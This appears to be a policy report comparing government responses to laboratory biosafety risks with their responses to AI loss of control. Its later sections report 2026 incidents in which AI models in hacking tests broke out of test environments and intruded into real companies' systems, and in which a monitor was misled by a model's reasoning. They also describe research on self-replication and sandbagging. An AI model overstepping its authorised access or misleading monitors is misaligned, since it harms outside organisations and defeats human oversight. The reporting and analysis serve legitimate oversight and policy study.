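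Suppose that each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a pathogen deliberately and a one-in-100,000 chance of releasing one by mistake. If the number of people with access grows from 5,000 to 15,000, the yearly chance of a deliberate release rises from about 0.5% to 1.5%, and that of an accidental release from about 5% to 14%. These figures are invented, and better vaccines might still justify the expansion. But a government would have to weigh the added risk against the benefit, and no American agency had the job of doing so for the whole country.

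The government did respond to the danger from insiders. In 2012 it began requiring laboratories to assess the reliability of staff who work with the most dangerous select agents, including anthrax.

### Accidents from Sverdlovsk to Atlanta

The deadliest well-documented laboratory accident killed at least 66 people, far more than the anthrax letters did. It happened in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. American officials had treated the outbreak mainly as evidence of an illegal weapons programme, so it probably strengthened the case for acting against attackers more than the case for laboratory safety.

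The 1977 influenza pandemic, a much larger disaster, may also have begun with a mistake. An H1N1 strain spread around the world from China and the Soviet Union and killed about 700,000 people, by one common estimate. The strain was almost identical to viruses from around 1950. Influenza mutates constantly, so more than 25 years of circulation should have changed it, and most researchers think someone had kept it in a freezer.

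Researchers disagree about whether the virus escaped by infecting a laboratory worker or spread from a vaccine trial that used live virus. In 2015 Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall judged a failed vaccine trial or a similar test more likely than a laboratory escape. In either case, nobody is known to have intended a pandemic.

Later escapes were smaller. *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed* (Casagrande, 2019) describes a 2004 accident at a Beijing laboratory that caused a SARS outbreak, with about one death, a dozen serious illnesses and hundreds of people quarantined.

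In the United States, several lapses came to light in summer 2014, though nobody fell ill. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta sent colleagues anthrax that they mistakenly thought they had killed, and dozens of people may have been exposed. Another CDC laboratory had shipped a sample of harmless influenza that was contaminated with a deadly bird flu strain. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room.

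This record proves that accidents happen but does not give a reliable estimate of how often. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, point out that the United States had neither a standard system for recording accidents and near misses nor a count of its high-containment laboratories. Their company, Gryphon Scientific, assessed the risks of pathogen research for the government after the 2014 incidents. It found that human error was the main source of risk, but had so little data from biology that it borrowed error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. It could therefore compare the risks of different experiments but not estimate the absolute risk of an accident.

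Better records have helped make flying safer. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks before, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US government then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame. By Ritterson and Casagrande's account, the accident rate has since fallen to about a third of its early-1970s level, though other improvements surely contributed.

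Evidence about accidents is therefore weak partly because governments have neglected them. A government that doesn't collect data on a risk will keep finding that the data are poor. The same could happen with AI if developers do not have to report near misses.

### Laboratories without a single overseer

After 2001, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), repeatedly examined who was responsible for these laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) called for a national strategy to oversee them. Their number had been growing since the 1990s and grew faster after the anthrax letters. GAO said each department had considered only the laboratories its own mission required. No single agency tracked the total or was responsible for safety in all of them.

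In July 2014 GAO again found that oversight was fragmented and relied largely on laboratories to police themselves, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The select agent programme had legal force, but it was split between two agencies and covered only laboratories that worked with listed pathogens. In 2017 GAO examined that programme, which oversaw 276 high-containment laboratories, and concluded that it "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight", The Scientist reported. One problem, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, was that some agencies oversaw their own laboratories.

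Britain gave more authority to one body. New high-containment laboratories there need its approval or a licence, The Scientist noted in its report on GAO's 2009 findings. Britain strengthened this system after an accident in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright and infected nearby farms. The government then made the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, responsible for inspecting work on both human and animal pathogens. Preventing accidents was already that agency's core task, whereas the American agencies' main jobs were research, public health and defence.

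### The rules on risky research, 2014 to 2026

American restrictions on risky research mostly concern gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do some of these experiments to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, but an altered virus could also start one if it escaped.

| Date | Measure | What happened |
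|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause in federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Ended in December 2017 |
| December 2017 | Health department reviews risky projects before funding them | Reviewed only a handful of projects |
| May 2024 | Wider oversight of research on dangerous pathogens, planned for May 2025 | Trump ordered a replacement a day before the start date |
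| May 2025 | Order to suspend potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and write a new policy within 120 days | New policy was more than ten months late |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding for seven kinds of experiments | Phasing in |

The first restriction came only about three months after the 2014 incidents. Casagrande calls it the first American moratorium on life-science research funding imposed over safety concerns. It affected a narrow group of experiments, and the permanent review system took another three years.

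President Trump's order of May 5, 2025, which also called for stricter synthesis screening, went further. NIH began to act on it within two days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. But the White House missed its September deadline for the new policy, and the American magazine Reason (2025) quoted a critic who saw no practical reason for the delay.

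The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026. It works like this:

1. Before applying for federal money, researchers must say in writing whether their work could make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways. These include helping it spread, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen.
2. If an experiment is likely to do so and the consequences for society could be serious, the government will not fund it. The ban also covers mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.
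3. If the outcome is only possible, a new independent board examines the project's risks, benefits and safety plan before an agency decides whether to fund it.
4. Researchers who discover during a project that their work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and tell their funder within 24 hours.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy starts from what an experiment might cause. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for more for up to five years.

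Not all scientists who wanted tighter rules were satisfied. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of them, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

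The policy was still unfinished in late 2026. Agencies had until October 18 to create the independent board and until November 17 to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy seems to give them until January 2027 for the guidance. Institutions have until January 16 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

Private research is mostly outside the ban. An institution that takes federal life-science money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work each year, but one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. The policy also excludes most purely computational work, though the White House is to convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

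### Comparing money, law and speed

Government efforts against attacks and accidents differ most in funding. Sell and Watson counted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence from fiscal 2001 to the 2014 budget request. Most of it also served other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for natural outbreaks, but $13.9 billion, or about $1 billion a year, went to programmes solely for defence against deliberate attacks.

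By contrast, Casagrande found almost no federal money for research on how laboratory accidents happen and how to prevent them, and no agency whose mission was to fund it. He proposed spending $10 million a year on this research, less than 0.2% of NIAID's budget. Even if Congress had agreed, programmes solely for defence against attacks would have received about 100 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because it compares spending on vaccine stockpiles with spending on research. Laboratories also pay for safety officers, training and protective equipment, but nobody has added up those costs, and an anthrax vaccine works as well after an accident as after an attack. Still, research on accidents was cheap enough that cost can hardly explain its neglect. The National Science and Technology Council (2022) published a federal roadmap for biosafety and biosecurity research, which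 showed official interest but did not set a budget.

Governments also neglected attack prevention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated that less than 2% of bioweapons-related funding from 2001 went to stopping states and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using such weapons. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) labels $264 million of an $11.3 billion request as prevention, a category that covers attacks, accidents and natural outbreaks. Governments may therefore seem to prioritise attacks over accidents partly because they favour vaccines and emergency plans over prevention of any kind.

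After 2001, US law was clearly stronger against biological attacks than against accidents. Congress backed the select-agent rules with prison sentences, while the restrictions on gain-of-function research have been funding conditions that the next president can rewrite. The difference is smaller for recent measures, since the 2026 policies on risky research and synthesis screening both rely mainly on federal grants. The research policy is arguably stricter, because it bans experiments outright, while the screening policy requires checks on purchases.

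The first responses to attacks and accidents were both fast. The select-agent law took eight months and the 2014 pause took three. But the response to attacks was more sustained. Biodefence spending stayed at several times its 2001 level for more than a decade, whereas GAO was still reporting serious weaknesses in laboratory oversight eight years after it had asked for a national strategy.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

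A laboratory is much easier to regulate than an AI model because it has an owner, an address and freezers that an inspector can open. The government pays for much of the riskiest research, so it can stop an experiment by withholding a grant. Most frontier AI, by contrast, is funded by private investors, and a model can run in many places at once. Governments could still inspect the company that trains the model, but they would need new legal powers.

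Pathogens also don't try to deceive the people who handle them. Officials who accept that a technician can drop a tube may still doubt that an AI system would hide its intentions. Governments' record on biological risks can therefore show whether they neglect unintended harm, but not how they would treat a danger as unfamiliar as misalignment.

The dispute over covid-19's origin complicates the comparison further. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. Fear of laboratory accidents was once common across the political spectrum, according to Reason, and three administrations had restricted risky research. The dispute made the issue partisan, which may explain why the 2025 order was so severe and why scientists who might have welcomed the new rules earlier are suspicious of them.

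Rivalry with another state helped to shape even the 2026 policy, which is only partly about accidents. It bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", a group that includes China.

### What the case implies for the five explanations

The evidence explanation is somewhat weaker in biology. Officials knew that laboratory accidents had killed people, yet they barely funded research on the risk, even though they could have learned much more about it for a few million dollars a year. But evidence still mattered, since the 2014 pause followed real incidents. Supporters of this explanation could also reply that no recent American accident had killed as many people as the anthrax letters did.

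Agencies' missions explain more than a preference for acting on attacks over accidents does. Departments built the laboratories they needed for their own work, no one was required to assess the combined risk, and some agencies inspected themselves. Britain relies on a workplace safety regulator instead, which suggests that this arrangement was a choice.

The case weakens the claim that rivalry always prevents restraint. The United States paused some of its gain-of-function research in 2014 and banned more in 2026 without waiting for China to do the same. However, these experiments offer far less military and economic power than advanced AI, so they were easier to give up.

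Such neglect can occur without industry influence. Universities and government laboratories do much of the research on dangerous pathogens, and no group of companies as rich as the AI developers was defending it. Scientists did lobby against restrictions, and agencies relied on their advice, much as officials now rely on AI companies. But the scientists' influence does not explain why the government failed to fund safety research, which would not have restricted anyone's work.

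The early years fit well with experiments in which people judge deliberate harm to be worse than accidental harm. Five murders, just after a much larger attack, led to billions of dollars in new spending, while the accident at Sverdlovsk had mainly increased fear of Soviet weapons. But a government can also have a good reason to spend more on defending against attacks, because an attacker can choose the most harmful pathogen, place and time, while an accident can release only what is already in the laboratory.

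## Whether the AI agent escapes of 2026 changed what governments do

Events in the summer of 2026 provide more direct evidence than laboratory accidents of how governments respond to loss of control. From July, four leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests, although nobody had meant them to. Politicians reacted within days, but by early December the United States had passed no law in response and the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation.

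### What the companies disclosed

| Disclosed in 2026 | Who ran the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Models left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three models had entered the systems of three organisations since April |
| August 4 | AISI | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet |
| August | Meta | A model entered another company's systems |
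| September | Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies |
| September 9 | Anthropic | A fourth incident had occurred in January |

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports the Meta case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports the Google case.

Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests asked a model to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests had left a connection open. In July, Anthropic therefore considered the incidents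 closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

On September 9, Anthropic changed its assessment and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

Researchers got much of the evidence by restarting a model partway through a run, changing the information available to it and recording what it did next.

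- **Claude Mythos 5** had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. It kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that it was not, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **An internal research model** had stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. In most replays it carried on, so the original outcome may have been luck.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.

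In a simulated test based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to what they would do on a real network.

Anthropic was assessing its own products, but its conclusion is more credible because it was less flattering than the company's first account. METR also agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

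### How far the escapes were from strict loss of control

The incidents were deviations, the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, and far from strict loss of control. The known harm was limited, and the companies could stop their models easily. Anthropic found no sign that its models hid evidence, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

The easy recovery is weak evidence that people could regain control of a system that resisted them. In most of Anthropic's cases, nobody had to catch the model, because the run ended on its own after 10 to 34 hours. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic overlooked the January incident until August. A model trying to stay on an outside system would have had months to do so.

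Better monitoring would help, but a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, which matters for loss of control. When Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the incidents, they reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

### The official responses

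| Date in 2026 | Response | Type of measure | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | White House monitors OpenAI's disclosure | Unclear | No binding measure |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly loss of control | Not law |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, on independent audits | Both | Not law |
| By August 5 | White House talks privately with AI companies | Unclear | Voluntary pact in September |
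| August 10 | Letters from 51 House Democrats, who also call for hearings | Loss of control | No legal force |
| October | Two senators ask for tests of sandbox evasion | Both | No legal force |
| By October 14 | European Commission requests information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Both | Commission assessing the replies |
| By December 4 | Commission prepares formal investigations | Both | Not yet open |

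None of these responses has come with publicly identified new money.

### The Kill Switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the American proposal that deals most directly with loss of control. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), it would work like this:

1. The bill covers AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies that offer such systems to others must be able to shut them down.
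2. A company must report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
3. The department, acting through CISA, can order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. It must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.
4. The company can appeal but has to obey in the meantime. Defying an order can cost it up to $20 million a day.

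One trigger for such an order is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a model. The bill applies even if control is easy to regain, so it covers much milder events than the *International AI Safety Report* does.

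Yet the bill would probably not have covered the escape that helped inspire it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that an identical event would not seem to trigger the emergency power, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and one of the models involved was an unreleased OpenAI model.

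Some exemption makes sense, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in a sealed environment. Congress could still end the exemption when a model leaves that environment. The bill comes close by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also presents the bill as a remedy for what happened in June, when the Commerce Department had to use an export law against Anthropic's models. That case does not fit the bill's triggers well either, because the bill requires an incident to have occurred. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Commerce acted after learning that researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards.

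### The audit bill and the rest of Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on the same day, could apply to more of what happens inside a company. According to BillTrack50, licensed independent organisations would assess the largest developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That could include a model still in testing, although a break-in at one company would hardly count as catastrophic.

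The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that a revised outline from November 19 would let states keep stricter rules, but that no new bill text had followed.

The escapes probably influenced both proposals less than their introduction two days after OpenAI's disclosure suggests. The Kill Switch text is dated July 13, eight days before that disclosure. The audit proposal goes back at least to June 4, when the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

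Before OpenAI disclosed the escape, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had also called for the National Security Agency to test the most powerful models. He then cited the escape as a reason for government testing, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026). The escapes gave these legislators a new argument for measures they already supported.

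Neither bill has moved far. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two committees in July. Other AI bills have also moved slowly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

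Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it fails, he will be in a better position to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House in the next Congress.

In their letters, the Democrats asked how the agents had escaped, how OpenAI had monitored its tests and what Anthropic had changed since. They also called for hearings. Twenty-nine of them signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Congress does not seem to have investigated quickly, since on September 29 the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, was still advising it on how to investigate (Toh, 2026, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*).

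The White House worked mostly out of public view. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure and followed events closely. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August 5 officials were privately discussing safety measures with companies, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

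### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission is the only authority in the table that has used existing legal powers over AI developers. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor use of their models. She added that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

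Formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg account cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

The legal basis is uncertain, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. The European and American texts have a similar weakness, since both leave testing alone on the assumption that it is safe.

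### Whether these were security failures

It was common to describe the escapes as security failures, but many officials did not adopt this framing, which would let them hand the escapes to cyber agencies and ignore the models' behaviour. OpenAI called its case an "unprecedented cyber incident", and *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) called it a cybersecurity incident. The House Democrats treated the escapes as closer to a national security problem, but they also asked whether models had evaded their safety controls. Lieu and Virkkunen both spoke openly about human control.

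Officials who read Anthropic's account in July had good reason to see its four incidents as the result of a configuration mistake, and that view was partly right. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended, and a secure test environment protects outsiders whatever a model does.

The security explanation fits the other cases less well. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so an accidental connection cannot explain what the model did with it. After September 9, officials also had the developer's own judgement that its models were partly at fault.

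A hypothetical example shows why it helps both to prevent accidental internet connections and to make the model less likely to attack real targets. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 hacking tests, one in 10,000 is accidentally connected to the internet, and the model attacks a real target in 80% of those, for a total of eight attacks. Halving the number of accidental connections would reduce the total to four, while lowering the model's attack rate to 30% would reduce it to three. Doing both would leave one or two. Only the change to the model would still help once customers deliberately connected it to the internet.

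### Comparison with the June action on hacking

American officials acted much more forcefully in June, when a report about possible misuse prompted export controls that took Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks. The escapes had real victims in July, but more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, officials are not known to have restricted any model in response.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in official concern, though. Commerce barred only foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check customers' nationality in real time. The June action also covered models that customers could already use, whereas the escapes happened in tests the companies could stop themselves. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found signs of the problem.

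Export control law also suited the case in June, but it is a poor tool for making a company run its internal tests safely. That helps explain the slower response in July, but not why Congress has yet to give officials a better tool.

### How the five explanations fared

| Explanation | Prediction | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Action rises in step with the evidence | Officials in several countries paid more attention | Real break-ins led to weaker American action than possible misuse had |
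| Mission fit | Agencies take up familiar parts and neglect the rest | The Kill Switch bill relies on CISA | The bill would also give CISA unfamiliar work on loss of control |
| Rivalry | Governments fund research and tests but resist limits | The United States imposed no new limits on development | No major new American funding for alignment research is known |
| Industry influence | Voluntary pacts come well before binding rules | Private talks and a voluntary pact came first in the United States | The Commission used its legal powers |
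| Psychology | A vivid incident matters more than studies, perhaps briefly | Bills and letters followed quickly | Work on both bills began earlier, and attention lasted into December |

The mission-fit explanation accounts well for who investigated why the models had behaved as they did. In Anthropic's case, the company itself and METR, a private organisation, investigated, and no American agency is known to have done so. The explanation accounts less well for what happened in Europe, where the AI Office already had authority over advanced models and used it.

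The industry-influence explanation also correctly predicted the American sequence, but an administration that disliked regulation might have chosen a voluntary pact without any pressure from companies. The companies' behaviour was also mixed, since they provided much of the evidence that led to calls for regulation, and Anthropic used its September assessment to argue for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development.

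The order of events gives some support to the psychological explanation. Both bills and the House letters came before Anthropic's September assessment, even though that assessment was stronger evidence of misalignment than the July disclosures. American legislators seem to have responded more to the first news of an escape than to the careful study of what had gone wrong. It is harder to tell whether the continued attention shows that officials learned something lasting or were reacting to each new story, since new incidents kept coming to light through September.

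Five months is also a short time for a legislature to respond. Congress took eight months to pass the select-agent law, even after the anthrax murders of 2001. At that pace, a law prompted by OpenAI's disclosure would not pass until the end of March 2027.

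## Whether governments with the same evidence set the same rules

All governments can read the same published research on loss of control, but they have not set the same rules. By early December 2026 the European Union and California had binding laws that cover the risk, and New York's was due to take effect in January. Britain and the American federal government had no such law, and China dealt with the risk mainly in guidance.

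What officials have been told does not easily explain the differences in rules. China and the United States were among the 30 countries that nominated experts to advise on the first *International AI Safety Report*. Uuk and colleagues advise both the EU's AI regulator and national institutes to give loss of control attention in proportion to the evidence, without dismissing the risk.

### What the European Code requires

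The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives more detailed guidance. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act either way. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

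Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that a signatory must assess however unlikely it thinks they are. Loss of control is one. The others are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents, help with large cyberattacks, and manipulation of people on a large scale. For loss of control, the procedure is roughly this:

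1. The developer writes scenarios in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
2. It tests the model and tries to make sure that the model is not deceiving the testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. Qualified outsiders must usually test it too.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the model with risk tiers that it has defined itself. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached.
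4. It continues to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it.
5. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead.
6. It reports serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five if there has been a serious cybersecurity breach. The second category includes a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage.

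The third step is the weak point because a developer could set its most dangerous tier as high as suits it, and the Code contains no official threshold for the AI Office to compare it with.

The Code also requires less evidence than American federal policy does. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess because data are missing or poor, whereas CAISI's remit stresses "demonstrable risks". Officials in Brussels and Washington could agree that the evidence for loss of control is "weakly plausible", but only those in Brussels would have a text under which that is enough to start work.

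Even so, parts of the Code fit misuse better than loss of control. Developers must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and may also include its tendencies in the definition. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about. That standard is sensible for weapons but reveals little about what a model does unasked. The reporting deadlines depend on harm or a breach, so a developer that caught its model deceiving it would have no fixed deadline for reporting this if the deception did no damage.

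### What the Commission can enforce

For the first year after these duties took effect, the Commission could only talk to developers about them. Since August 2, 2026, it has had three main powers, which Christoph describes as steps of increasing severity:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
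3. It can order a developer to comply, to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can back these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding and then close the case.

The AI Office has been cautious so far. It treats informal talks as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. After models escaped in the summer, it did use its power to request information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office asked, among other things, whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

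The AI Office is also small. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more. A staff that size may be enough if it concentrates on the few companies with the most advanced models.

### Britain's institute without powers

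AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and much of its research concerns loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the steps of self-replication: obtaining a model's weights, acquiring money and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. That December it reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, though in simplified settings. It also studies ways to contain a model that might be misaligned.

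AISI's change of name in 2025 moved its emphasis towards misuse. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of its work, and announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. He mentioned risks from the models themselves only towards the end, among the "risks of tomorrow". But AISI continued to work on them. It launched its alignment fund five months later, and in October 2025 a minister still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The American institute's new remit that year left out loss of control.

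Ministers once intended to legislate. Kyle had promised to put the voluntary codes on a "statutory footing" and make developers release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In March 2025 the government still told Parliament that it meant to legislate on the most powerful systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By June 2026 it was instead offering a bill to help businesses test new products, and a minister told the Lords that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

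Regulating AI where it is used suits many risks. A health regulator can check how a hospital uses a diagnostic system, but it has no authority over a model that misbehaves inside its developer's laboratory, where the escapes of 2026 began.

At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave another reason. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law and a shortage of data centres already made it impossible to build superintelligence in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material may be sued, but nobody has forbidden it to train. Even if Narayan were right, British copyright law would not stop a developer from training a system in Texas.

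Two other motives seem likely. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. AISI's good relations with companies may also make a law look unnecessary. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister boasted in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Companies might be less open with a body that could punish them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

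### China and South Korea

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published it in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator. It warns that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control, and it recommends ways for people to step in and cut a system off in an emergency. But the framework is only guidance, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

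The rules that did bind Chinese companies at that time were mostly about content. Under measures from 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A technical standard sets out the tests, which include sampling questions from a bank of at least 2,000 and checking that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The standard is formally voluntary, though regulators rely on it. An earlier version, from 2024, included a warning to watch for AI that could deceive people or replicate or modify itself, but no test for any of these, even though China had a strong regulator.

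The mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, covers technical limitations, misuse and potential loss of control. The institute does research and does not enforce rules. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to manage safety risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

### Federal practice and two state laws

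The US federal government relies on voluntary tests and, when it is alarmed enough, on export controls, as in June 2026. No federal law requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model or to report that they have done so. California and New York require some of this under state law.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user, so the definition explicitly includes loss of control.

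New York's RAISE Act originally set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and then had it amended to follow California's definitions closely.

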